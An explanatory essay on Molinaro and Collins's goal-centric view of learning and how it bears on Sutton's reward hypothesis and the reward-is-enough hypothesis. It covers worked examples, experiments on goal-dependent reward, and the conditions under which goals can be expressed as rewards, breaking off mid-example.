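# Molinaro and Collins's goal-centric view of learning and the reward hypothesis

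## The reward hypothesis and the question it leaves open

In their review article *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2023), Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argue that a person's current goal determines how they represent a situation, which actions they consider and which outcomes they find rewarding. A theory of learning therefore has to explain how people choose their goals, which most theories take as given.

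Molinaro and Collins do not openly challenge two claims from artificial intelligence research, though their article is easy to read as an attack on both. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to collecting as much as possible of a single numerical signal, the reward. The *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, from *Reward is enough* by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), is that pursuing such a signal is enough to produce intelligence. The accepted manuscript of Molinaro and Collins's article, from June 2023, does not mention the reward hypothesis or cite *Reward is enough*. It does cite the field's standard textbook, which Sutton co-wrote and which contains his hypothesis. It also builds on *Where does value come from?* (2019), in which the Oxford psychologists Juechems and Summerfield opened with the reward hypothesis and asked how it could apply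 to animals at all.

### Two skiers on one slope

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Psychologists use the term for a theory of how animals learn, and computer scientists use it for a family of methods for training machines. Molinaro and Collins illustrate the field's basic terms with two skiers looking down the same slope, one trying to find friends and the other trying to win a slalom race.

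A *state* is the learner's representation of its present situation, which it uses to choose an action. Much the same light reaches both skiers' eyes, but the racer mainly notices the gates, while the skier looking for friends mainly notices the people. An *action* is anything the learner can do to change its state. The racer considers only lines that pass the gates in the correct direction, while the other skier wants the shortest path and can ignore the gates. A *reward* is a single number that the learner receives after an action and tries to accumulate, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. The racer gets a high reward for a fast finish time, and the other skier gets one for reaching the friends.

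Most moments of a descent bring no reward, so the learner needs some other way to judge them. It uses *value*, the total future reward that it expects from a state or an action. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a constant factor γ for each step of delay:

value of a state = expected total of (next reward + γ × the one after + γ² × the one after that + …)

Suppose that finding the friends gives a reward of 10, that the skier will find them on the third move from here, and that γ is 0.9. The skier's current position then has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and the position one move further down has a value of 9.

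No skier knows these numbers at the outset. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the learner compares its estimate of a state's value with the reward it then receives plus the discounted value of the next state. It corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. If a skier values the first position at 5 and moves from there, without reward, to a position worth 9, the discounted value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The error is 3.1, and at a learning rate of one tenth the estimate rises from 5 to 5.31. Neuroscientists adopted the theory in large part because of this calculation. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) cites the 1997 finding that the activity of dopamine cells in the brain encodes the same error.

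An engineer who wanted two robots to ski like these two people would give each robot its own reward function to learn from, which is consistent with the standard theory. But only the skier's goal, not the slope, determines which function belongs to which skier. Molinaro and Collins therefore define reward relative to the learner's current goal.

### What the two hypotheses claim

Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...", called reward.

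In the definition, *scalar* means a single number, so a learner who cares about both speed and safety must trade one against the other at some rate. *Cumulative* means the total counts, so a learner may accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *Expected* means an average over possible chance outcomes. *Received* means the signal comes to the learner, which cannot set it at will. The phrase "well thought of" makes the hypothesis a claim about adequate description, so Sutton could be right even if no creature had such a number in its head.

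Reward in this sense also differs from pleasure. Taha, reporting on a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain, but both gave reward a fundamental role in human decisions.

Simple goals are easy to write in this form. A robot that should leave a maze quickly can get −1 for every step it spends inside, and a chess program can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Silver and colleagues add that a single number can express weighted combinations of aims and attitudes to risk. It can also capture a goal that nobody can spell out, if a person watches the behaviour and scores it. Whether *every* goal can be written this way is a mathematical question. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling,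 Martin and colleagues work out the conditions that goals must meet.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is a different kind of claim from the reward hypothesis, and Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two. They write that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent that acts in its environment. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. The reward hypothesis is that every goal can be captured by a reward, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what happens when a learner pursues some reward in a rich enough world. Either could be true without the other. A machine that pursued a crude reward might still become intelligent even if a few human purposes could not be expressed as a single number, and a learner that pursued a reward might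 never acquire language even if every purpose could be expressed that way.

Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, the reverse of hunger. To keep hunger low in a real forest, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where it did. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel doesn't need a separate reward for memory or deceit, because keeping hunger low already requires both.

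Silver and colleagues prefer this single objective to a separate one for each ability because it explains why the ability exists. Studying perception as the task of labelling pictures correctly can show how an animal tells a crocodile from a log, but not that it does so to avoid being eaten. They also expect a general objective to cover what specialists find hard to formalise, such as calming an angry aggressor, and to determine how the abilities fit together. Their best evidence comes from the game of Go, which researchers had long split into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective. They had trouble joining the parts. AlphaZero learned from a single reward at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and developed new openings and an integrated style of play.

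The rules of Go already determine who has won, so AlphaZero's designers only had to copy the result into the reward function. In less tidy settings, Silver and colleagues have a reason not to worry much about where a reward comes from, because they think almost any reward will do. They suggest that a machine that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, building tools and founding a company. They name satiation as the squirrel's reward, but say that survival time, pain or reproductive success would call for similar abilities. This position is reasonable for explaining intelligence in general, but it is less useful to a psychologist who wants to know what a particular animal or skier is after.

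### Who supplies the reward

An engineer supplies the reward for a machine. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards a quick arrival and penalises traffic offences. In a video game, the designer can use the score as the reward. A program that learns Ms. Pac-Man receives each change in the score as a number through a separate input, whereas a human player has to see the score on the screen, along with the ghosts and the pellets.

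Animals in the wild have no engineer or score, and nothing else in nature adds up the consequences of an act and assigns a reward. Juechems and Summerfield call this difficulty the *reward paradox*, since in the standard theory the environment emits the reward and the learner receives it. It is also not obvious that animals have any channel for reward apart from their ordinary senses. They taste an apple or feel the warmth of an embrace, and must compute how good those sensations are, so value "must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world".

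"Paradox" is a strong word for this, because defenders of the standard theory can answer it. They can count whatever computes the reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside the body, because the learner cannot alter it at will. Hunger then becomes a fact about the learner's environment, like the presence of an apple. Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for moods and convictions. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, but it is odd to treat a person's moral views as part of their environment. The reply preserves the formalism but does not explain the reward function, which is the part a psychologist was asking about.

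Another reply, given by Silver and colleagues, is that evolution supplied the reward function. They treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and suggest that animals learn during their lives from an internal signal that serves it. Juechems and Summerfield agree that inborn mechanisms exist for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But people also work hard to solve puzzles and climb mountains, where the only apparent reward is having finished. The dispute is still open, and De Font-Reaulx divides the current answers into *nativism* and a *goal-based view*. According to nativism, reward consists of inborn signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. This has the drawback of reducing science and love to means of triggering those signals. According to the goal-based view, which De Font-Reaulx credits to Juechems and Summerfield and to Molinaro and Collins, reward consists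 in achieving goals that a person has acquired.

### Goals as set points

Juechems and Summerfield take their own answer from the physiology of thirst and hunger. A body has *set points*, desired levels of water, energy or warmth, and a need is the gap between the present level and the desired one. They define reward as the amount by which the gap shrinks:

reward = distance to the set point before − distance to the set point after

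Take a scale of hydration on which the set point is 100 and a glass of water adds 10.

| Hydration before drinking | Hydration after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 95 | 105 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The water is the same in every row. For the thirsty animal, the reward equals the amount of water, as if the environment supplied one point of reward per unit. Juechems and Summerfield think this is why laboratory work has seldom exposed the problem. Experimenters keep a monkey thirsty, reward it with liquid and end the session when it no longer wants to work, just when the reward and the amount of liquid would begin to differ.

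Real animals have several needs at once, and the same rule extends to them if distance is measured across all the needs together. Suppose an animal is 30 units of food and 40 units of water below its set points. Its straight-line distance from the desired state is √(30² + 40²) = 50. Ten units of water reduce this to about 42.4, for a reward of 7.6, while ten units of food reduce it to about 44.7, for a reward of 5.3. The animal should therefore drink first. If it can get only water, the next three drinks of ten units bring rewards of 6.4, 4.4 and 1.6. Economists call this pattern, in which each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last, diminishing marginal utility, and here it follows from the geometry without any extra assumption about taste.

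Juechems and Summerfield take the bolder step of treating ambitions in the same way. They propose that people form new set points for things like financial security, moral worth or professional standing. A school student who wanted to choose a career by maximising reward would have to compare an impossible number of futures. On their account, she first settles on a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then does what brings it nearer. She applies to law school, studies for the entrance exams and turns down some evenings with friends. As evidence that even money can have a set point, they cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to stop work once they had earned a fixed sum, including on busy days.

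They also report their own experiment, in which volunteers ran a virtual zoo. On each trial a volunteer chose between an offer of lions and an offer of elephants. Pay depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. People gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the imbalance in their zoo. The choices alone prove little, because someone who wanted only money would also have sought balance. The brain scans are stronger evidence, because activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance, independently of the total number of animals and so of the overall payoff. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, since both animals ultimately earned money.

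They concede that set points do not explain all behaviour and that some of it comes from liking alone. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. People take another bite of dessert when they are full.

A deeper difficulty is explaining where the set points come from. Evolution can explain the set point for water, but hardly a wish to become a lawyer, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that they do not know how people arrive at such goals. They suggest that complex goals may develop as ways of meeting simpler needs, that people pick up goals from friends and advertising, and that the process is partly arbitrary. They cannot say that people choose a goal for its reward, because on their account reward is progress towards a goal the person already has. De Font-Reaulx objects to the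 whole goal-based view on the same grounds, arguing that acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, and that learning needs an aim, which the goal was supposed to provide. Molinaro and Collins accept that the theory becomes somewhat circular here, and they treat how people choose goals as a separate research question.

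## The argument that goals shape states, actions and rewards

Molinaro and Collins start from the parts of the standard theory and argue that something is missing from it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every form of reinforcement learning works with states, actions and rewards.
2. The learner's current goal alters all three.
3. A theory of learning is incomplete if it takes for granted something that alters every one of its parts.
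4. Therefore, a complete theory of learning must explain how learners select their goals.

Molinaro and Collins leave the premise about incompleteness implicit, and a critic could reject it. The critic could say that a psychologist can treat the goal as an input, just as an engineer can calculate how a bridge carries its load without a theory of why people cross it. This works as long as someone knows the goal. In most experiments the researcher assigns one, so ignoring where it came from does little harm. Outside the laboratory people usually have no instructions, and even inside it participants bring goals of their own. The conclusion is therefore strongest for a theory meant to predict what people learn when left to themselves.

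Most of the evidence concerns the claim that goals alter states, actions and rewards, and it leads Molinaro and Collins to redefine these terms. Google's machine-learning glossary gives a standard definition of reward as the "numerical result of taking an action in a state, as defined by the environment". They replace it with "a signal that measures the agent's performance with respect to its current goal". The older definition assumes that the environment determines the reward, and the reward paradox depends on that assumption. Under the new definition, the same outcome can bring different rewards to two learners, or to one learner at different times.

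### States

Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 volunteers to imagine they had crash-landed a cargo plane on a desert island. They could escape by lighting a signal fire or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. On the first day, the volunteers rated 120 objects for their usefulness in each task. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.12). For example, a wooden chair burns well but makes a poor anchor, while the reverse is true of a safe.

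On the second day, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner while the goal switched back and forth. On most trials they saw one object and imagined using it for the current goal, and on the rest they chose between two objects. Their choices followed how useful the objects were for the current goal and had no detectable relation to usefulness for the other goal or to monetary value.

The researchers then compared the patterns of brain activity that different objects produced. In several prefrontal regions, two objects produced similar patterns when they were about equally useful for the current goal, even on trials where the volunteers only imagined using them. A wooden chair and a metal chair look alike, but they differ greatly in usefulness when the goal is to start a fire. A large part of the visual cortex instead responded to each object's identity in much the same way under both goals.

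This is good evidence that a goal changes how the brain processes an object, but weaker evidence that it changes the *state*. Researchers associate some of these prefrontal regions with computing value, so a pattern that sorts objects by usefulness may already be an evaluation of them. An older experiment that Molinaro and Collins cite avoids this problem. Monkeys saw moving coloured dots and had to judge either their colour or their main direction, and activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which judgement the task required. Neither property is worth more than the other, so the difference is easier to interpret as a change in how the monkeys represented the dots.

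In their published commentary *Goal-free sensory encoding and learning*, Smit, Quek and colleagues object that the early stages of vision hardly depend on the task. They rely on electrical and magnetic recordings, which can track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. In one study, people saw two overlapping striped patterns and reported the orientation of one while ignoring the other. Early brain responses carried both orientations equally well, and the relevant one gained an advantage only about 230 milliseconds after the image appeared. In another study, people either looked passively at pictures of things like plants and waves or sorted them by whether they were alive or could move. The early responses were very similar in all cases. Smit and colleagues conclude that roughly the first 150 milliseconds of visual processing are largely automatic. They see no conflict with the scanner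 studies, since early visual areas also receive later feedback from the rest of the brain.

This objection does little to weaken the claim about states. The state is what the learner bases its choice on, and the volunteers on the imaginary island took about 1.5 seconds to choose. A goal could have no effect for the first tenth of that time and still determine the state they used.

Smit and colleagues also argue, more damagingly, that learners can acquire useful representations from exposure to regularities, without any goal. Artificial networks that receive no labels or rewards come to distinguish living from non-living things and large objects from small ones, and Smit and colleagues find it plausible that brains learn in a similar way. Molinaro and Collins describe states, actions and rewards as the central aspects of "any learning process", which is too broad if some learning involves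 no reward. Their argument is easier to defend if it is limited to learning which actions to take. Smit and colleagues accept that goals shape how people interpret and learn about the world.

### Actions

A child who tries a white yogurt from the right-hand cup and likes it could learn to reach to the right or to choose white. Rmus, Zou and Collins (2023) use this example in *Choice type impacts human reinforcement learning* to show that the same movement can count as two different actions. They tested the difference with a card game in which people learned by trial and error which of three boxes each card belonged in. The boxes had coloured labels that changed places between trials, and players chose a box by pressing the key for its position.

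In some rounds the correct box for a card was always in the same position, so the player could learn to press one key. In others it was always the same colour, and the player had to find that colour before pressing a key. The researchers announced the rule at the start of each round and showed the boxes for a full second before the card, which gave players time to locate the colours. The 62 players in the first experiment still learned the colours more slowly and less accurately than the positions.

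Their mistakes help to explain why. When players chose the wrong box in a colour round, they tended to pick the position that had more often been correct for that card. Colours did not interfere with learning positions. A second experiment, with 57 players, varied the number of cards from two to five to separate the contribution of *working memory*, the small store of information that people are currently using. Rmus and colleagues traced the slower learning to weaker use of working memory and found no comparable slowing in gradual learning from reward.

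The instruction to sort by colour changed what players treated as an action, as Molinaro and Collins's argument requires, but players still gave some credit to key presses they knew were irrelevant. The experiment therefore supports the claim that goals influence which actions a learner considers, but counts against the stronger claim that goals determine them.

### Learning from a meaningless picture

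Molinaro and Collins open their article with a scene from Roald Dahl's novel *Matilda* because the food in it stays the same while its reward changes twice. Bruce Bogtrotter steals a slice of chocolate cake and enjoys it. The headmistress then forces him to eat a whole cake in front of the school. This makes him feel sick until the other children start to cheer, and he finishes the cake with new energy.

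Psychologists usually recognise two kinds of reward. *Primary* rewards, such as food and water, meet biological needs, and *secondary* rewards, such as money and points, become appealing through association with primary ones. Showing that a goal can create reward by itself requires an outcome of neither kind. McDougle and colleagues used abstract, fractal-like pictures in a 2022 study, which Molinaro and Collins summarise and then replicate with a different task in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. The experimenter labels one picture the goal and another the non-goal, and the learner then makes a choice and sees one of the two as feedback. In comparison rounds, the feedback is points.

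McDougle and colleagues found similar learning signals in the brain's dopamine regions for goal pictures and for points, although the signal for goal pictures did not reach statistical significance in one part of the striatum. People learned less well from the pictures than from points. Participants whose prefrontal cortex responded more strongly when they first saw the goal showed more reliable reward signals later.

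In the replication, participants learned which of three keys went with each of six images. A correct answer produced either "+1" or the goal picture, and a wrong answer produced either "+0" or the non-goal picture. Participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each point or goal picture, which showed whether they had recognised a success.

| | Participants | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal pictures |
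|---|---|---|---|
| New goal picture on every trial | 90 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Same goal picture throughout | 93 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33. Even when the goal picture changed on every trial, participants learned far more than that from pictures that had meant nothing to them a few seconds earlier. Molinaro and Collins tested three explanations for why they did worse than with points:

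- **Failure to recognise the goal.** This explains little. Participants rarely made mistakes when collecting, and those who made more of them with pictures than with points did not show a larger gap in learning.
- **Load on working memory.** This explains much of it, because keeping the picture fixed reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 3. A fixed picture also gave participants more time to become attached to it, however, so the comparison does not isolate memory.
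- **A weaker reward.** Participants rated goal pictures as slightly less rewarding than points (3.4 against 3.6 out of 5 when the picture was fixed). Their liking for the fixed goal picture over the non-goal picture grew during the experiment, from no real preference to 0.65 points on a five-point scale.

In a later experiment, reported in *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins told 90 participants that their goal in some rounds was to avoid "+1" and receive "+0", an outcome people normally try to avoid. Participants managed this, averaging 77% accuracy compared with 83% in normal rounds, and the gap narrowed with practice.

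The same experiment complicates the claim about reward. The model that best fitted participants' choices combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens whatever response a person makes, largely regardless of the outcome. It fitted better than models that gradually correct values, as standard reinforcement learning does. Achieving the goal still matters in this model, because working memory records which responses succeeded. But participants may have remembered what worked, without the goal producing a reward that slowly adjusted their expectations. The brain scans of McDougle and colleagues are better evidence that goals produce such a reward and that people learn from it gradually. Together, the studies firmly establish that a goal can turn an arbitrary outcome into a sign of success, but how the learner uses that sign is less certain.

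### Why one dollar can feel better than another

Goals may also affect rewards that already have a value. Winning $1 feels much better when the possible prizes were $0 and $1 than when they were $1 and $10. The usual explanation is *range adaptation*, in which the brain rescales each outcome between the worst and best available. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people want to pick the best option on offer, and that succeeding is a reward in its own right:

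experienced reward = ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × outcome

The goal signal is 1 if the person picked the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight the person gives this signal. Suppose ω is 0.5 and money is scaled so that $10 counts as 1 and $1 as 0.1.

| Possible prizes | Prize won | Reward in the goal model | Reward under range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $1 | $1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 | (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1 |
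| $1 or $10 | $1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | (1 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0 |

Both models explain the example, and also a mistake that loses people points when options appear outside their original setting. In earlier experiments with 800 participants, one symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time and another gave 1 point three quarters of the time. The first was worth more than three times as much on average, but participants had learned about it alongside a better option and about the second alongside a worse one. When the two symbols later appeared together, participants chose the first only 42% of the time.

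To distinguish between the models, Molinaro and Collins designed and preregistered an experiment with two sets of three symbols. Each set had a symbol worth about 14 points, one worth about 50 and one worth about 86. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared in a pair with the worst one, so choosing it often achieved the goal. In the second, it often appeared with the best one, so choosing it usually missed the goal. Because both sets had the same range, range adaptation predicts that people will value the two middle symbols equally.

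When the two equivalent symbols were paired, the 50 participants chose the one from the first set 76% of the time. They estimated that it was worth about 56 points and the other about 39. Molinaro and Collins found the same pattern in a second sample and in a control experiment that kept unavailable symbols on the screen. Keeping them there made it less likely that participants were treating each pair as a separate context with its own range.

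The older data are less decisive. Range adaptation fits one set, from 60 participants, slightly better, and the two models perform similarly on another. Molinaro and Collins also assume the goal. They infer from the choices that people were trying to pick the best option, whereas with the abstract pictures the experimenter told people what to aim for. They acknowledge that participants probably had several goals at once, including finishing quickly.

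### Compressing a goal into a rule

Keeping the goal picture fixed made learning easier, but it was unclear why. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) propose that a learner first holds the goal in working memory and compares each outcome with it. This lets the learner adopt almost any goal immediately, but it uses capacity that the learner also needs for remembering which actions worked. If the goals stay consistent, the learner can replace them with a short rule, such as "all the goal pictures are purple", and move the rule to long-term memory. Similarly, a chess beginner might start with particular winning positions in mind and later replace them with the rule "control the centre of the board".

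Molinaro and Collins call this rule a *compressed reward function*. More generally, they define a goal-dependent reward function as "a mapping between an outcome space and scalar rewards". The learner therefore still receives a single number for each outcome, as in the standard theory, but the goal determines that number.

The first experiment varied the number of goals. Its 54 participants again learned which key went with each of six images. In different rounds, the feedback came from one, two, three or four pairs of goal and non-goal pictures. The screen showed the pair that applied before every choice, so participants never needed to remember more than one. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the number of pairs rose, and even with a single pair they did worse than with points. They recognised goal pictures equally well in every round, which suggests that the extra pairs interfered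 with learning the keys rather than with identifying success.

Molinaro and Collins infer that participants tried to keep the whole set of goals in mind although the task did not require it. But with more pairs, participants also saw each picture less often and had more chances to confuse one with another. The second experiment, with 51 participants, removed these differences. The feedback pictures were eight figures combining two shapes, two colours and two fills, and four of the eight were goals. In *compressible* rounds, one feature was enough to identify a goal; for example, every filled figure might be one. In *incompressible* rounds, all three features mattered. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Someone who knows only that a figure is filled and orange then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly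 whether it is a goal.

Participants learned the keys more accurately in the compressible rounds, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, though nobody told them to look for a rule. Repetition cannot explain this, because they saw the same number of goals equally often in both kinds of round. Difficulty in recognising the goals might, because participants were much worse at collecting the right figures in the incompressible rounds. But the people whose recognition suffered most were not reliably those whose learning suffered most, and the advantage remained after a statistical correction for collection errors. Recognition probably accounts for some of the effect but not all of it.

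Another clue is how quickly people collected, since learners who no longer have to compare each outcome with a remembered goal should respond faster to a success. The average time to collect fell from 422 milliseconds in the first half of the experiment to 316 in the second, and it fell more sharply in the compressible rounds. People who collected faster in one kind of round than in another also tended to learn better in it. The time they took to choose a key had little or no such relationship with learning, so general alertness is an unlikely explanation.

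Four additional experiments, two of them re-analyses of the 2023 data, address some alternative explanations. Showing each goal picture more often did not improve learning when there were too many goals to hold in mind. Learning got worse when a picture was the goal on some trials and the non-goal on others, which would be surprising if people could assign value to a new goal without effort.

The evidence for compression is indirect. Molinaro and Collins did not model how people turn examples into a rule, and they note that the link with collection speed is only a correlation. People who have already learned the keys expect to succeed, and that expectation alone could make them collect faster. A compressed rule may also leave out part of what made a goal worthwhile. Molinaro and Collins connect this danger with *value capture*, the tendency to replace rich values with simple metrics.

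The participants were all students at the University of California, Berkeley. The goals were simple pictures that the experimenter chose and displayed before every decision, whereas a person who resolves to get fit has to choose the goal, keep it in mind for months and decide what counts as reaching it.

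## Whether goals replace reward or depend on it

Outside the laboratory, nobody gives people a picture as their goal, so a theory that derives reward from goals has to explain where the goals come from. Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other, in which a person gives each possible goal a value and chooses among them. But if goals get their value from reward, reward is still more basic than goals, and the article departs less from Sutton's hypothesis than it seems to.

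### How people choose goals

In Molinaro and Collins's example, a student considers becoming a doctor. She may know from experience what achieving similar goals has brought her, infer that the job pays well, or copy a parent. Even very weak social ties can lead to copying. For example, wearing the same colour of T-shirt often leads people to take up one another's goals.

Someone who always chose the goal with the highest known value would never discover better ones. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people explore partly by following *learning progress*, the recent change in how well they achieve a goal. Suppose a guitarist is practising three pieces:

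| Piece | Success last week | Success this week | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A guitarist who wants success plays A, and one who wants progress plays B. A guitarist who cares about both might score each piece by a weighted sum of its success and progress. A then scores 0.9 times the success weight, while B scores 0.5 times the success weight plus 0.2 times the progress weight. She chooses B if the progress weight is more than twice the success weight. Once she has mastered B, she stops making progress on it and looks for something harder, but she avoids C while it remains impossible. This fits the experiments that Molinaro and Collins review, in which people moved to harder tasks as they improved on easier ones.

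In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) let 175 people choose their own goals in an online game about alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions, added ingredients in some order and saw whether the flask filled. Players received no reward for success other than seeing the flask fill.

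The researchers suspected that the usual measure of progress misses some learning. Someone trying to open a combination lock has a success rate of zero until the last attempt, yet each failure rules out a combination. The researchers called this hidden improvement *latent learning progress*. For example, a two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes, so a player who had tried six without success had made no visible progress but had eliminated half of them. Latent progress explained the players' choices better than visible progress did, although players differed in their strategies.

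The designers supplied the list of potions, so the study shows how people select goals, not how they invent them. Its models also give each potion a value and correct that value by a fraction of the error after every attempt. This is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to goals instead of actions, which suggests that reward-like signals help determine which goals people pursue.

### The circle between goals and rewards

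Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory becomes circular, because goals determine what is rewarding and rewards determine how valuable goals are. They argue that this circularity probably exists in the mind and may explain familiar behaviour. Achieving a goal brings reward, which raises the goal's value and makes the person more likely to choose it again. Interests and habits could develop this way. In addiction, a drug boosts reward and so keeps the person pursuing drug-related goals.

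This reply explains how goals change over time. Suppose someone values playing the guitar and playing chess at 5 each, happens to choose the guitar, and gets a reward of 10 for learning a song. At a learning rate of one tenth, the value of the guitar rises to 5.5, and she is more likely to choose it tomorrow. Tomorrow's goal depends on today's reward, which depended on today's goal, so the explanation isn't circular.

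The reply doesn't explain why some goals are worth more than others. If achieving any goal brought the same reward, the best plan would be to adopt the easiest one, such as staying in one's chair. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) similarly call the circularity "vicious" in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, because if goals determine a person's values, those values cannot also select the goals. A higher standard for choosing between goals would need its own justification, and so on without end.

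Molinaro and Collins partly explain where goals get their value by tying the value of some goals to inborn set points, such as those for hunger and thirst. A liking for learning progress could be another source, because someone who chooses goals for the progress they offer must already want progress. Both explanations rely on reward that exists before the person chooses a goal. Goals can determine much of what people find rewarding, but the theory still needs some reward that does not come from the current goal.

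### Three claims about reward

Whether any of this conflicts with Sutton, or with Silver and colleagues, depends on which of three claims is in dispute:

1. Human reward is fixed and comes from outside the person.
2. A single-number reward can express every goal.
3. Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

The evidence counts against fixed, external reward. In the experiments with goal pictures and with "+0" as the target, an instruction was enough to change which outcomes people treated as successes. But Sutton does not defend a fixed list of rewards. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), he said that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include the value people place on understanding the world. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called the reward function arbitrary. For animals in general, he suggested a reward for avoiding pain and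 acquiring pleasure, and he thought there should also be a component for understanding the environment better.

Sutton is less willing to say that people choose what rewards them. Taha reports that Sutton and Haas described motivations as involuntary, since a person who likes pizza cannot decide to dislike it. This is compatible with the experiments if people choose their goals but have an inborn rule that makes it rewarding to achieve whatever goal they have adopted. Molinaro and Collins think that evolution probably produced the machinery that regulates reward, but they find it hard to believe that it could account for the variety of things people find rewarding, such as finishing a Sudoku puzzle. The evidence therefore rules out a fixed list of rewarding outcomes, but people could still have a fixed rule that determines which outcomes are rewarding.

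### Expressing a goal as a number

The experiments do not touch the claim that a single-number reward can express every goal. A defender of the reward hypothesis only has to add the goal to the state. The reward function then has two inputs and can be written r(state, goal). For the two skiers it might look like this:

| State at the end of the run | Reward if the goal is to find friends | Reward if the goal is to win the race |
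|---|---|---|
| Beside the friends, after a slow run | 10 | 0 |
| First across the finish line, friends elsewhere | 0 | 10 |

The whole table is one reward function. When a skier changes goals, the function stays the same and only the column that applies changes. But the table does not specify which goal to adopt. A skier who could switch goals at will would earn 10 in either state by adopting the goal she had just achieved. To prevent this, the function must also specify how much each goal is worth, which is the question that made the theory circular.

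Not every goal has a suitable reward function, and Bowling and colleagues proved which ones do. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of everything the agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. A reward function can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
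- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** A preference between A and B stays the same if both options carry the same chance of turning into C instead.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience.

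John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had already shown that the first four conditions allow a single number to represent how good each whole history is. An agent could treat each change in that number as a reward, but it might have to remember its entire past to calculate the change. The condition about time removes this problem, because the reward for a step then depends only on that step:

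value of a history = reward for its first step + γ × value of the rest

Here γ can vary from step to step, whereas in the usual formula it is constant.

People's choices often violate conditions like these. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so inconsistent behaviour does not show that the goal is inconsistent. A better challenge is a goal that seems sensible but breaks a condition.

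### The parent and the coin

Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, Ana and Ben. The parent does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either of them outright. If Ana getting the treat is worth 10, Ben getting it must also be worth 10. The expected value of the toss is

½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

This is no better than choosing a child. Different numbers would not help, because an average cannot be higher than the larger of the two values.

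The preference violates independence. The parent is indifferent between giving the treat to Ana and giving it to Ben. If each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by "Ana gets the treat", Ana is certain to get the treat under the first option, and the second becomes the coin toss. Independence requires the parent to be indifferent between these as well, but the parent prefers the toss.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has seen the result. If it landed heads, Ana gets the treat under either option. If it landed tails, the options differ only in whether Ana or Ben gets it, and the parent does not mind which, so the toss seems to add nothing. The parent can answer that the toss gave both children a chance, which matters even to the child who lost.

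A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept this answer and write the toss into the outcome. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different history from "Ben gets the treat because the parent picked him". If fairness is worth an extra 2, both possible results of the toss are worth 12:

½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12

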